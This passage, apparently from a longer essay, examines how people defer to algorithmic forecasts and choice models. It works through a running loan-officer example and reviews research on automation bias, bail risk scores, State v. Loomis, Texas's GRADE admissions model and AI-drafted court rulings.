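Lawyers had a similar argument about what the law is. In *The Path of the Law* (1897), the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes defined the law as nothing more than prophecies of what the courts will do. He asked readers to think like a bad man, who doesn't care about right and wrong but wants to know what will get him punished. Holmes's definition works well for this man's lawyer. If she tells him that a contract is safe to break and the court makes him pay, her advice was wrong.

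The definition works badly for the judge. H. L. A. Hart, a British legal philosopher, objected in *The Concept of Law* (1961) that a judge who punishes an offender treats the legal rule as her guide and the offence as her reason. She isn't using the rule to estimate how likely she is to punish him. If the law were only a prediction of her ruling, she could look it up to learn how she was going to rule but not how she should. Any ruling would then be right, much as any forecast shown to the fully deferential officer turns out to be accurate.

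Holmes's account still fits some of what judges do. A trial judge may reasonably predict how an appeal court will treat her decision, because that is somebody else's choice. She may also follow her own earlier rulings because people have relied on them, or because similar cases deserve similar treatment. She can weigh those reasons against others. A choice model trained on her rulings gives her the kind of prediction Holmes's bad man wanted. It could be very useful to a lawyer appearing before her, but she can't use it to decide the case.

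### When past choices are good evidence

People sometimes have good reasons to consult their own record, such as having forgotten why they used to do something. Suppose the loan officer began refusing applicants with short accounts five years ago, after several of them turned out to have forged their invoices. She no longer remembers this, but her 80 refusals in 100 cases are evidence that she once had a reason, and she would be sensible to look for it before lending to the plumber. If she finds it, she can ask whether it still applies, since the bank may now check invoices with the customers who paid them.

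The record is evidence of this kind only if her earlier refusals reflected her own judgement. If she made most of them by following the model, they reveal little about any reasons she had.

Forecasts are also useful for planning around known weaknesses. Vavova (2016), in *Deliberation and prediction*, compares two people who each have a 30% chance of running a marathon, one because she needs to win a place in a lottery and the other because she has kept only 30% of her past exercise resolutions. A bookmaker should offer the same odds on both, but the second person would be wrong to view her chances as she would a lottery, because whether she keeps training is up to her. Treating it as out of her hands might even cause her to fail.

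Vavova doesn't conclude that the second runner should ignore her record. A long-time smoker who knows how often people fail to quit can arrange support and avoid trying to quit during a stressful month. If the officer's record shows that she approves almost anything late on Friday afternoons, she can stop deciding applications then. She would be using a forecast of her own choices to make better ones, and if she succeeds, the forecast will be wrong.

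### Believing that an AI has already predicted the choice

In *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, Naito and Shirado (2026) tested whether a prediction can affect people who never see it. They used a version of Newcomb's problem, a puzzle from decision theory. Participants could take two boxes or only Box B. Box A always contained $1, while Box B contained either $3 or nothing. The experimenters told participants that an AI had already predicted their choice, and that Box B contained $3 if the AI had predicted they would take only that box. Nobody learned the prediction before choosing.

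Since the contents are already fixed, taking both boxes always pays $1 more. But a participant who thinks the AI is usually right may expect $3 if she takes only Box B and $1 if she takes both. In an experiment with 601 people, 15.3% took only Box B when they believed a random device had filled it. When they wrongly believed that an AI had predicted their choice, the share was 45.0%, or 42.0% if they had first chatted with the AI.

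When the prediction is correct, taking one box pays $3 and taking both pays $1, so people who believed in the AI had a financial reason to give up the sure dollar. A loan officer isn't paid extra for matching a forecast. The experiment shows that many people will believe an AI can predict their choice, even without evidence of its accuracy, but it doesn't show that they would obey a forecast they had read.

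Even the financial reason for taking one box was weak for the typical participant. On average, participants in the AI groups thought the AI would match their choice about 62% of the time. If a participant treats her choice as evidence about the prediction, taking one box is worth 0.62 × $3 = $1.86 and taking both is worth $1 + 0.38 × $3 = $2.14. One box is the better bet only if the AI is right more than two-thirds of the time. People who took one box also didn't rate the AI as significantly more accurate than people who took both, so belief in its accuracy can't be the whole explanation.

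The effect also occurs with human predictors. In hypothetical stories about job interviews, phone plans and freelance work, participants gave up the sure gain 10.6% of the time without a predictor, 26.7% with an AI predictor and 36.6% with a human expert predictor.

In a final experiment, 201 people played five rounds and learned the prediction after each one. For half of them the supposed AI always predicted one box, and for the rest it always predicted both. Across the two groups, the share of correct predictions rose from 50.7% to 59.2%. Judged by that rate alone, the AI would have seemed to be getting better at predicting people, although its predictions never changed. Naito and Shirado call the rise a self-fulfilling prophecy, but much of it may have a simpler cause. When the AI always predicted both boxes, Box B was always empty, and people learned to take the dollar.

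### Moving towards the score

*Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* (Bauer and Gill, 2023) reports the best experiment here on people who do see the forecast. In it, 566 people played the borrower in an investment game. An investor could keep 10 units of money or hand them over, in which case the borrower received 30 and could return any amount of it. Before deciding, most borrowers were told that either a machine-learning model or a rule based on human experts' judgements had predicted whether they would return more than 10 units. Each of these borrowers said what he would return under either prediction, before learning which one applied to him. The researchers could therefore see how people reacted to false predictions as well as true ones.

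Borrowers who heard nothing about a prediction returned 12.15 units on average. When the model predicted generosity and the investor had seen the prediction, borrowers returned 13.45. When it predicted selfishness and the investor had seen this but invested anyway, they returned 9.13.

Borrowers changed their behaviour mainly when the prediction was false. Bauer and Gill used a survey question to classify borrowers as generous or selfish. Generous borrowers returned 13.73 units without a prediction and 9.49 when told they were predicted to be selfish. Selfish borrowers returned 9.41 units without a prediction and 12.46 when told they were predicted to be generous. Predictions that fitted the borrower's type made no significant difference. The classification is rough, since the survey question correctly sorted only 63.4% of the borrowers who saw no prediction. But the pattern is what one would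 expect if people move part of the way towards a forecast, because a forecast that already fits them would change their behaviour little.

Borrowers' beliefs about what the investor expected shifted in the same direction, which may explain why they changed their behaviour. The source of the prediction also mattered in one case. When human experts had predicted selfishness and the investor had invested anyway, borrowers returned 12.03 units, about as much as with no prediction. Bauer and Gill suggest that borrowers saw ignoring an expert as a sign of real trust and felt they should reciprocate, whereas they assumed investors had little faith in the algorithm to begin with.

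These were single games for small sums, at 10 US cents a unit, and players faced no debt collector or damage to their credit record. A real borrower is less free to behave as badly as a low score predicts. If the effect does carry over to real loans, though, showing applicants their scores undermines the remedy of forecasting what will happen if the bank lends. The forecast "If you lend, the chance of default is 6%" stays accurate when only the officer reads it, but the plumber may repay differently once he has read it too. In the experiment, disclosure made the model's predictions 19.4% more accurate because people changed their behavior to match them.

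## Why decision-makers defer, and how to measure it

A loan officer who sees "Refuse" on her screen could still spend twenty minutes reading the plumber's file. Researchers have found several reasons why people in her position often don't, and some have little to do with whether they think the model is right.

### Errors of commission and omission

An error of commission is following an automated aid's wrong output when other available evidence contradicts it, as when the officer refuses a good applicant because the screen displays "Refuse". An error of omission is missing a problem because the aid gave no warning, as when she overlooks a forged invoice that the screen didn't flag.

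In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka tested 80 students for both on simulated flights. The students used a joystick to keep a moving target centred, watched a set of gauges, and pressed buttons as their aircraft passed points on a map. Some had an aid that prompted them to respond. They knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right.

The aid gave no prompt for six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed 2.44 of these six on average, and students without it missed 0.18. The aid also gave six wrong prompts, and students followed 3.92 of them on average. Nearly a quarter of the students followed all six.

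Students with the aid still gave more correct responses overall, 88.67 out of 100 against 83.68 without it, because most of the prompts were right. The new errors would not be visible from the totals alone.

*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) divides the bias into weak and strong forms. In the weak form, the officer follows the output without opening the bank statements that contradict it. In the strong form, she reads the statements and follows the output anyway. Making the statements easier to open doesn't help an officer who has already read them. Skitka's flight experiment can't separate the two forms, because it recorded what students did but not whether they had looked at the gauges.

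### Attention, anchoring and trust

The simplest explanation is that checking takes effort and people are busy. Skitka's students stopped watching for events that the aid was supposed to catch. But students with the aid were no better with the joystick than students without it and found the session just as difficult, so it isn't clear that they used the attention they saved on anything else. Jovchevski and colleagues review research showing that people also show automation bias when they have only one task. Alberdi et al. (2009) warn that calling such errors "over-reliance" can misidentify the cause and lead employers to prescribe training that won't help.

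Another cause is anchoring, the pull that a number exerts on later estimates. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. The experts first worked alone, then repeated the task after a two-week break with an AI's estimates on the screen. Researchers often measure the pull of advice with this formula:

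weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If the loan officer first puts the plumber's risk of default at 6%, reads a forecast of 14% and settles on 10%, the weight is 4/8 = 0.5. The weight would be 0 if the officer ignored the forecast and 1 if the officer adopted it. In a related statistical model, Rosbach and colleagues found that the AI's figure counted for nearly as much as the expert's own first estimate, and for more under time pressure.

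Some of this may not be anchoring. An expert's second estimate would probably have differed from her first anyway. Since she and the AI were judging the same tissue, her second estimate might have been closer to the AI's figure even if she had never seen that figure. The experiment had no group that made both estimates without seeing the AI's.

The experts' estimates were more accurate on average with the AI, but adopting its answer created more mistakes than it corrected about whether an estimate should be above or below 25%, the level needed for one kind of DNA test. Jovchevski and colleagues report that experts adopted the AI's contrary answer in 67 of 560 assisted estimates, which corrected 29 mistakes and created 38.

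Trust can also grow with every correct output. An officer who has checked 50 outputs and found them all right starts to feel that checking is a waste of time, but a model that is wrong 5% of the time has about an 8% chance of passing 50 checks in a row. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a 1998 study in which experienced pilots made more errors of omission than inexperienced ones. But Rosbach's more experienced pathologists relied on the AI less. One possible reason is that the pilots had spent years with automation that worked, while the pathologists had gained their experience by looking at slides.

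People can follow a machine's advice even when they underestimate its accuracy. The students in Skitka's study guessed that the aid's prompts were right about 82% of the time, below the true figure of 94%, yet they followed most of the wrong ones. The label alone can also matter. Jovchevski and colleagues describe a trust game in which some players had already judged that their partner was very unlikely to cooperate. Of these players, 6% cooperated without advice, and 44% did when advice labelled as an AI's encouraged them to. Advice labelled as an expert's had no significant effect.

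For a choice model, a run of correct outputs is especially weak evidence, since the officer may have made them correct by following them.

### A rational user with one wrong belief

Better reasoning would not prevent all of these mistakes. In *2-Step Agent*, Nyberg, Tugnoli and colleagues (2026) simulated a doctor who revises her beliefs exactly as probability theory requires. She chooses between a low and a high dose of chemotherapy after seeing an outcome model's forecast of how long the patient will live. The model doesn't take treatment into account, so its forecast reflects whatever treatment past patients received. If it predicts two months, a high dose might help if past patients received very little treatment, but would probably only add to the patient's suffering if they received the heaviest treatment available.

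A simplified version of the simulation shows how the doctor can go wrong. Suppose a typical patient lives four months without the drug and one more month for each unit of it. Past patients received 12 units, so the model correctly predicts 16 months. The doctor wrongly believes that they received 30 units, so she concludes that 30 units added 12 months, or 0.4 months per unit. She now expects only four more months from raising the dose from 10 units to 20. She requires five to justify the higher dose, so she gives the lower one, and the patient loses ten months. Without the forecast, she would have kept her correct belief about the drug and given 20 units.

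On these figures, the doctor's decision changes only if she overestimates past doses by more than a factor of two. In simulations where her only mistake was about how well the drug worked, the forecast corrected it and her patients did better. Nyberg and colleagues simulated only one forecast at a time, so their results don't show whether a doctor would discover her mistake after seeing many patients.

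A loan officer could make a cruder error of this type by mistaking a choice model for an outcome model. The model predicts "Refuse" based on her own past refusals, but she assumes the prediction is based on repayment records and raises her estimate of the plumber's risk.

Users also rely on their own beliefs to fill in whatever a forecast leaves out. In an experiment reported in *On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions* (Gillis, McLaughlin and Spiess, 2021), people estimated strangers' scores on a maths test with the help of an average for similar test-takers. When the average combined men and women, participants predicted lower scores for women than for men, although the women had done better. When the researchers gave separate averages for each sex, the predicted gap disappeared.

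### Blame and the cost of an override

An officer may also follow a model that she thinks is wrong if overriding it could get her into trouble. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) asked American adults, German adults and German doctors to judge an imaginary malpractice case. A cancer patient was harmed after her doctor accepted or rejected an AI's advice about her dose. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonably careful doctor could have made the same decision.

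When the AI had recommended the standard dose, Americans rated accepting the advice at 5.45 and rejecting it at 4.74. German doctors and German adults showed similar gaps. However, a doctor who rejected this advice also gave an unusual dose, and participants may have objected to the dose itself. Among doctors who gave the same unusual dose, Americans still gave a higher rating when the AI had recommended it (5.16) than when the AI had recommended the standard one (4.74). German doctors also judged the doctor more favorably when the AI had recommended the unusual dose, while German adults made little distinction.

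When the AI had recommended an unusual dose, all three groups rated accepting and rejecting it about equally. Blame therefore seems to fall most heavily on someone who departs from both the AI's recommendation and normal practice. An officer who overrides a choice model risks this blame because the model predicts what she normally does, so overriding it will usually look like a departure from both.

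*Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) models this kind of pressure mathematically. In the model, advice changes what a person believes, and it also changes what she wants to avoid, because a mistake is worse for her if she made it against the recommendation. Economists usually assume that advice affects a decision only by changing beliefs.

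In the plumber's loan, for example, there was £1,500 to gain from repayment and £12,000 to lose from a default, so the officer's threshold for lending was a default probability of about 11%.

Now suppose the screen displays "Refuse", and a default after an override would feel to her like a further loss of £12,000. Her threshold falls to

1,500 / (1,500 + 12,000 + 12,000) = 5.9%.

The plumber's risk is 6%, so she refuses him. She has not changed her mind about his chances of repaying, and she knows the bank would make an average of £690 on loans like this.

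The extra £12,000 might represent an audit, a reprimand or a lawsuit. It could also come from loss aversion, the tendency to feel losses more strongly than equal gains. If the officer compares each result with what she would have got by following the recommendation, and weighs losses twice as heavily as gains, the extra cost is exactly £12,000.

A recommendation to lend can also put pressure on a loan officer, but usually less than a recommendation to refuse does, because nobody finds out when the officer refuses someone who would have repaid.

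McLaughlin and Spiess proved that as these extra costs rise, people follow recommendations more often and their decisions get worse for the organisation. In some cases any recommendation is worse than none, because the officer stops acting on things that only she knows. The proof assumes that she and the bank agree about the basic costs. If she was too lenient to begin with, the pressure might improve her decisions. The proof also assumes that she makes good use of her own information, but Goldberg's psychologists were so inconsistent that a model of them did slightly better than they did.

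In another version, every override has a cost, even if it turns out to be right, such as the time the officer spends writing a justification. She then lends to the plumber only if that cost is below £690. The threshold is this high because the model assumes she weighs the bank's gains and losses as her own. A salaried officer feels only a small part of them, so half an hour of paperwork could be enough to stop her.

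### GRADE

The computer science department at the University of Texas at Austin built a burden of this kind into its PhD admissions. Waters and Miikkulainen (2013) fitted a choice model, GRADE, to the admissions committee's decisions on 1,467 applications from the previous four years. For each new applicant, GRADE predicted the probability that the committee would offer a place and converted it into a score out of 5, like the scores reviewers gave.

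In 2013, the department used these scores to sort 588 applications into 27 likely admissions, 148 possible ones and 413 likely rejections. Reviewers had to read only the middle group in full. For the others, they checked the score against information the model lacked, such as publications and awards. A reviewer who agreed with the score could move on, but one who disagreed had to do a full review and enter their own score.

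A full review took about 20 minutes and a check about four. Each of the nine reviewers had roughly 46 likely rejections. These would take about three hours for a reviewer who agreed with every score and more than 15 hours for one who disagreed with every score. Waters and Miikkulainen estimate that the new process took 145 hours of reviewers' time instead of 549.

GRADE predicted 87.1% of the 2013 decisions correctly. The committee admitted only 92 applicants, so predicting that everyone would be rejected would have been correct 84.4% of the time. Reviewers could also see GRADE's scores, and where they had only checked a file, the committee ranked the applicant by GRADE's score. Some of the predictions may therefore have been correct because the scores influenced the decisions. Reviewers didn't see the scores in a trial the year before, which would have been a better test of accuracy, but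 the published accuracy figures are for 2013.

Some evidence suggests that the shortcut did little harm. A few reviewers ignored their instructions and did 150 unnecessary full reviews. Waters and Miikkulainen report that these reviews did not affect the outcome. But these reviewers could also see the scores, and the files they reviewed were not a random sample.

The department used GRADE for seven years. Inside Higher Ed reports that at least one person looked at every application, and sometimes only one person did. Steve Rolston, who chaired the physics department at the University of Maryland, doubted that this was much protection, because knowing the algorithm's verdict "will inevitably bias the way you look at it". Manish Raghavan, who studies algorithmic bias, was surprised that nobody seemed to have audited the system's effects on different groups.

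According to Texas Standard, the department stopped using GRADE in early 2020. The department announced this on Twitter that December, after a PhD student at another university criticised the system. In the tweet, which the AI Incident Database reproduces, the department mentioned the potential for such systems to encode bias. A university spokesperson told Inside Higher Ed that GRADE had become too difficult to maintain.

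### When people ignore good advice

People also reject advice that would help them. In 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues documented algorithm aversion, people's tendency to avoid or discount an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even if it clearly does better than they do. Research that Rosbach and colleagues cite found that people typically move only about 30% of the way towards advice, when 50% would generally be reasonable for good, independent advice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that the size of automation bias seems to depend on the task, the interface and who is accountable.

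Aversion develops only when people can see that the model made a mistake. If the officer follows a recommendation to lend and the borrower defaults, she will hear about it, but if she follows a recommendation to refuse, she will probably never learn whether the applicant would have repaid. She could therefore come to distrust the model's advice to lend while still trusting its advice to refuse, even if both are wrong equally often.

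### Measuring deference

Suppose the officer's decisions match the model's output in 97% of cases. That alone doesn't show that she defers to it, since she may have reached the same views on her own.

To separate deference from independent agreement, the bank needs two figures. A0 is the share of her unassisted decisions that match an output she hasn't seen. A1 is the share that match when she has seen it. The deference rate, d, is the share of cases in which she adopts the output regardless of what she would have decided alone. In those cases her decision always matches. In the rest she decides as she would have done alone, and matches at the rate A0. So

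A1 = d + (1 − d) × A0,

which gives

d = (A1 − A0) / (1 − A0).

If A0 is 85% and A1 is 97%, then d = 0.12/0.15 = 0.8. In 100 cases, she would have disagreed with the model 15 times on her own, but she disagrees only three times after seeing its output. She defers in about 80 cases, and in 68 of those she would have made the same decision anyway.

The same 97% can imply very different rates of deference:

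| Unassisted agreement (A0) | Assisted agreement (A1) | Deference rate (d) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 97% | 0.94 |
| 85% | 97% | 0.80 |
| 95% | 97% | 0.40 |
| 97% | 97% | 0 |

The formula assumes that she is as likely to defer when she would have disagreed with the model as when she would have agreed. If she defers on routine files but thinks hard whenever an output looks odd, the true rate is higher than the formula's estimate. If she defers mainly on difficult files, where she would often have disagreed, the true rate is lower. The formula also counts persuasion as deference. An output might prompt her to reread a file, find a missed payment, and change her mind for good reason.

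The bank can't take A0 from old records, because its developers may have fitted the model to those decisions, and the applicants and the officer may have changed since. It also shouldn't let her choose when to look at the output, since she might look only when she is unsure. The bank should run the model on every case and hide the output in some, chosen at random. The two sets of cases will then be alike on average, apart from whether she saw the output. McLaughlin and Spiess suggest withholding outputs in borderline cases to reduce the pressure on the decision-maker, but that would measure A0 only for those cases.

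The bank can estimate d by random withholding with a few thousand files. If it hides the output in 500 files and shows it in 2,000, and finds the same 85% and 97%, a rough 95% confidence interval for d runs from 0.72 to 0.86.

However, the bank would need to repeat the measurement. After years of reading the model's outputs, the officer may start to decide as the model would even when the screen is blank. A0 would then rise and d would fall, even though the model's influence on her had grown.

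## Evidence from courts

Courts have used statistical predictions for decades, so there is fairly good evidence on how judges respond to them. Most of these tools are outcome models, which predict whether a defendant will miss court or commit another crime. They don't forecast the judge's own ruling, so studies of them show only how readily judges defer to machines in general. A few other systems show a judge what her colleagues decided in similar cases, or draft a decision from past ones. These are closer to choice models, but much less is known about their effects.

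### How often judges follow a risk score

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studies 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges decided between 2016 and 2020 in a large mid-Atlantic city. Each judge received a report with two scores from 1 to 6, one for the defendant's risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new arrest. The report recommended detention if the new-arrest score was 6. Otherwise it recommended release, often with regular check-ins. The tool's designers turned these forecasts into recommendations by choosing a cut-off.

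The judges overrode 18% of the recommendations, including 12% of those to release and 54% of those to detain, despite working in conditions that might encourage deference. They usually decided from the report before the hearing, without having spoken to the defendant, and hearings generally lasted less than five minutes.

The last figure is surprising if judges mainly fear blame, because a crime by someone the tool had recommended detaining would look especially bad. But these judges were legally supposed to release most defendants, and 83% went free before trial, so a judge who released someone was following normal practice. Some of the overrides may also have been accidental. Angelova and colleagues counted defendants as released if they paid their bail and as detained if they couldn't. If a judge set a high bail to keep a defendant in jail and the defendant paid it, that counted as an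 override.

The judges agreed with the tool 82% of the time, but that figure doesn't measure how often they deferred to it. Defendants close to the cut-off provide better evidence. The tool calculates a detailed score from 0 to 30 and then sorts it into the six levels, so defendants just above and just below the line between 5 and 6 are much alike. Release rates fell by nearly 14 percentage points at that line.

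This drop gives a rough estimate of the deference rate, d. Suppose judges deciding alone would release a share r of defendants near the line. If they defer in a share d of cases, they release d + (1 − d) × r of the defendants below the line and (1 − d) × r of those above it. The difference is d, so the judges deferred in about 14% of these cases. The true figure could be a little lower, since defendants above the line are slightly riskier. Judges may also defer more or less often in cases far from the line.

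A randomised trial provides cleaner evidence. Kosuke Imai, Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues gave judges the Public Safety Assessment, a pretrial score that combines nine factors, in some cases and withheld it in others. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on risk scores in criminal courts, reports that judges who saw the score followed its recommendation 70% of the time. Across 1,891 cases, the score did not significantly change how often judges wrongly treated defendants as dangerous or safe.

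The 70% could reflect some deference or none, depending on how often judges who couldn't see the score would have matched it.

An earlier experiment, begun in Philadelphia in 1981, used paper guidelines. John Goldkamp and Michael Gottfredson studied 16 judges and 1,920 cases. Eight judges received guidelines that suggested a range of bail decisions based on the seriousness of the charge and the defendant's estimated risk, and the other eight carried on as before. The judges with guidelines treated similar defendants more consistently, but they could depart from the suggested range and often did.

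Judges also seem to defer less to algorithms over time. Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac studied a score that Virginia introduced in 2003 to help judges divert low-risk offenders from prison. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that its influence on sentences declined. Green and Chen, in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, describe a similar decline in Kentucky, where judges often overrode recommendations to release defendants before trial.

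This is the opposite of what happened to the experienced pilots who had come to trust their automation. One possible reason is that judges, like the loan officer, mostly hear about one kind of mistake. For judges, that mistake is releasing someone who then commits a crime.

Recommendations can still influence judges. The economist Alex Albright compared Kentucky cases in which judges received an explicit recommendation with cases in which they did not. She found that a recommendation of leniency made judges more lenient in borderline cases, beyond any effect of the risk information itself. Albright suggests that the recommendation protects the judge from blame if the defendant later commits a crime. McLaughlin and Spiess's model of blame predicts the same response.

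Judges may also defer more to people than to scores. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a 1975 study in which judges claimed to weigh many factors when setting bail but appeared to rely almost entirely on the prosecutor's recommendation.

### Are the overrides any good?

The problem of selective labels makes it hard to tell whether judges are right to override a tool. The term means that outcomes are known only for cases decided one way. If a judge jails a defendant whom the tool recommended releasing, nobody finds out what the defendant would have done if released.

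Angelova and colleagues dealt with this by comparing judges who saw similar defendants but released different shares of them. Suppose that, among defendants with low scores, judges who release 80% see 16% of those released miss court or get arrested again, while judges who release 90% see 17%. Extending this trend suggests that a judge who released everyone in the group would see 18%, which is an estimate of what would happen if the court followed the tool. The researchers then compared each judge with the tool at the judge's own release rate, so that judges weren't rated worse just for releasing more people.

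On average, the judges' overrides raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. An estimated 90% of the judges did worse than the tool, 10% did better, and nearly 70% of all the judges chose their overrides no better than chance.

The researchers also built choice models, which predicted the judges' release decisions from the information the tool used. The weaker judges did worse than the model of their decisions, as Kleinberg and colleagues found with their predicted judge in New York, but the best judges did better. The best judges seem to have noticed things that mattered but weren't in the tool's data, and a choice model would have left those things out. Most of the judges would have done better by following a forecast of their own decisions than by using their judgement on the day, but about one in ten would have done worse.

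It would be hard for a court to let only the good judges override the tool. The good judges and the others had similar backgrounds, politics and years of experience, and they overrode the tool about equally often. The one notable difference was that the good judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. The results for individual judges were also too imprecise to show reliably who belonged in which group.

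The weaker and better judges did differ in what they paid attention to. The weaker judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicts little. They also became more likely to jail low-risk people if a different defendant had just been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, and this brought no detectable improvement in results. In a survey, they put far more importance on demographic factors such as race, while the better judges cared more about mental health, drug use and money.

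The trial of another tool, the Public Safety Assessment, had a different result. Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the score's recommendations misclassified more defendants than judges did on their own, and that too many of them were for cash bail. Judges who followed those recommendations less often may have been right to do so. The tool in the mid-Atlantic city was developed on local defendants and updated several times, which might explain some of the difference.

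Risk scores in general are only moderately accurate. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review of six pretrial tools whose AUC, a measure of how well a score ranks people, ranged from 0.64 to 0.73. Given a random defendant who got into trouble and a random one who didn't, such a tool scores the first higher between 64% and 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

### Who gets the benefit of an override

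When judges have the final say, they may follow a risk score for some defendants more than others. In Virginia, judges were more lenient than the score advised with some defendants, depending on their age, marital status and employment. Black defendants tended to get longer sentences than the advice implied. Green and Chen cite a study in Broward County, Florida, in which judges treated black defendants more harshly than white ones for crossing into a higher risk category. They also cite research in which the use of a risk score in Kentucky increased racial disparities.

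In an experiment, Green and Chen built a pretrial risk model from the records of 47,141 released defendants, using five facts about each, such as age and number of prior arrests. They built a second model for loans. People recruited online then used the models to help predict what defendants and borrowers would do. The researchers varied how they presented the model's output, and almost every version made people more accurate. But under every version, people misjudged their own accuracy and the model's, and they didn't rely on the model more when it performed well. They also showed racial bias in how they used it.

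The participants were members of the public with no training in bail or lending, so judges might do better. Still, the experiment helps explain how judges can override a model often but not do it well. A person needs some idea of when an adviser is wrong to benefit from its advice, and these participants had very little.

### What judges must be told

American courts have addressed this problem mainly by requiring warnings. Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to two charges involving a stolen car used in a drive-by shooting. At sentencing, the judge mentioned that COMPAS, a commercial risk score, rated him a high risk to the community, and gave him six years in prison. Loomis appealed, partly because the company that sold COMPAS kept its method secret.

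In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence. It allowed judges to consider the score, but not to use it to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long. A judge who considers it must also explain what other factors independently support the sentence. Any report that includes the score must warn the judge that:

- the company does not disclose how COMPAS weighs each factor;
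- the score relies on data about groups, so it can identify groups of high-risk offenders but not a particular high-risk individual;
- some studies have questioned whether it rates minority offenders as high risk disproportionately often;
- it compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody had yet completed a study to validate it for Wisconsin;
- its developers designed it to help prison authorities with matters such as treatment and parole, and not for sentencing.

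These are sensible warnings about a forecast. The second and fifth also explain why a forecast of reoffending isn't a recommendation about a sentence. But the warnings don't give the judge the score's error rate or help her recognise when the score is wrong.

The duty to give independent reasons is also weaker than it sounds, because a judge can justify almost any sentence by other factors, such as the seriousness of the crime or the offender's record. The trial judge in Loomis's case later said that he would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS. He may well have been right, but nobody could check, because he had not recorded a decision before seeing the score.

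### Systems built from judges' own rulings

A judge can believe a risk score and still decide differently, for example because she thinks a year in jail is too harsh a way to prevent a missed court date. A forecast built from past rulings already includes how judges usually weigh those harms. It will also agree with most judges most of the time, so a low override rate would be even weaker evidence of deference than usual.

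The simplest example is the Judiciary Sentencing Information platform, an online tool from the US Sentencing Commission, the agency that writes the federal sentencing guidelines. A user enters the main guideline that applies, the offence level and the defendant's criminal history category. The tool then shows how many defendants matched that description over the past five years, what share went to prison, and the average and median length of their prison terms. It excludes people who received shorter sentences for helping prosecutors.

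The tool describes past sentences, but a judge can easily read the median as a forecast of her own sentence or as a suggestion. The choice of cases to include therefore matters a great deal. The figures for sentence length cover only people who went to prison. If four of ten similar defendants got probation and the other six each got ten months in prison, the tool would show an average of ten months, while the average across all ten is six. The judge can see that only 60% went to prison, but if she anchors on the number of months, she will start from the harsher figure.

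The Commission introduced the tool in 2021 and made it available to everyone, instead of withholding it from some judges at random. Its effect on sentences is therefore hard to separate from everything else that has changed since then.

Chinese courts have gone further. The Supreme People's Court has required judges since 2020 to search for similar past cases in certain types of dispute, and court software can suggest them automatically. Some courts, including ones in Jiangsu province, have also used systems that check a judge's draft. Such a system typically works as follows:

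1. The software extracts the main facts from the case file, such as the charge, the sum of money involved and whether the defendant confessed.
2. It finds past rulings with similar facts and works out the usual range of outcomes.
3. It compares the judge's draft with that range.
4. If the draft falls too far outside the range, the software warns the judge, and it may alert a senior judge as well.

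The judge writes a draft before the warning appears, so a court that keeps the drafts can see how often judges changed their minds after the warning. But if the same software suggested similar cases earlier, the draft was also written with its help.

The warning implies that a judge must explain a ruling that departs from the forecast. It turns a prediction of her ruling into a standard for it, as if the detective's record of what people bought in Anscombe's story had become the shopping list. If the warning also reaches her superior, she has more reason to avoid an override, even a correct one. A court that introduces such a system should expect its rulings to become more alike whether or not the earlier ones were right, so greater consistency is poor evidence that the system has improved them.

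How much this matters depends partly on the country. *JudgeGPT* (Ferrari, Narang and Chien, 2026) compares the use of AI by courts in Brazil, China and the United States, and emphasises differences in governance, data and local conditions. An American federal judge has life tenure and can ignore the Commission's figures, but a Chinese judge who ignores a warning may have to answer to a supervisor.

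In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association, which runs private hearings for parties who want to avoid court, introduced an AI arbitrator for construction disputes that the parties argue entirely in writing. It analyses the claims and drafts the decision, called an award, which a human arbitrator reviews and can change before issuing it. Developers trained the system using more than 1,500 past awards.

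The human arbitrator is in much the same position as the admissions reviewers at Texas who checked GRADE's scores. Approving the draft takes less work than writing a different one, and the arbitrator reads the AI's conclusion before reaching their own. American courts rarely overturn an arbitrator's award because it was wrong on the merits, so this review may be the last check. The Association could measure how much arbitrators defer to the AI by asking them to decide a random sample of cases before seeing the draft.

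### When AI drafts the ruling

Many judges now use general-purpose AI. Axios' *May (A)I approach the bench?* (2026) reports that 60% of 112 judges surveyed by Northwestern University researchers had used at least one AI tool, and just over 22% used one weekly or daily. The judges also said that adoption was outpacing training. These figures don't show whether any of the judges let AI write their rulings.

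A chatbot's draft ruling can become the judge's decision in the same way, even though the chatbot usually isn't a choice model of the judge, since it hasn't been trained specifically on her decisions. Unlike a risk score, the draft also includes reasons.

Legal Theory Blog's *De Oliveira on the AI Judge and the Future of Judicial Power* (2026) carries the abstract of a paper by Northon Salomão De Oliveira, a Brazilian lawyer who makes a common objection to AI in courts. He argues that a court has authority over the parties only if a human judge has written reasons specific to their case and can defend them. He says statistical systems can't provide such reasons because their outputs are only correlations. This seems right about a risk score of 6, but a language model can write pages of reasons specific to the case. The judge may then find those reasons convincing without having considered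 what could be said on the other side.

In *Against AI-Shaming v2*, an essay dated December 4, the law professor Lawrence Lessig (2026) discusses the rise of AI-written judicial opinions. In the first *Against AI-shaming*, which Willison (2026) excerpts in *A quote from Lawrence Lessig*, he points out that important people constantly rely on others to write for them, and everyone accepts it. He argues that if ordinary people are to be shamed for using AI, the powerful should be shamed for using staff.

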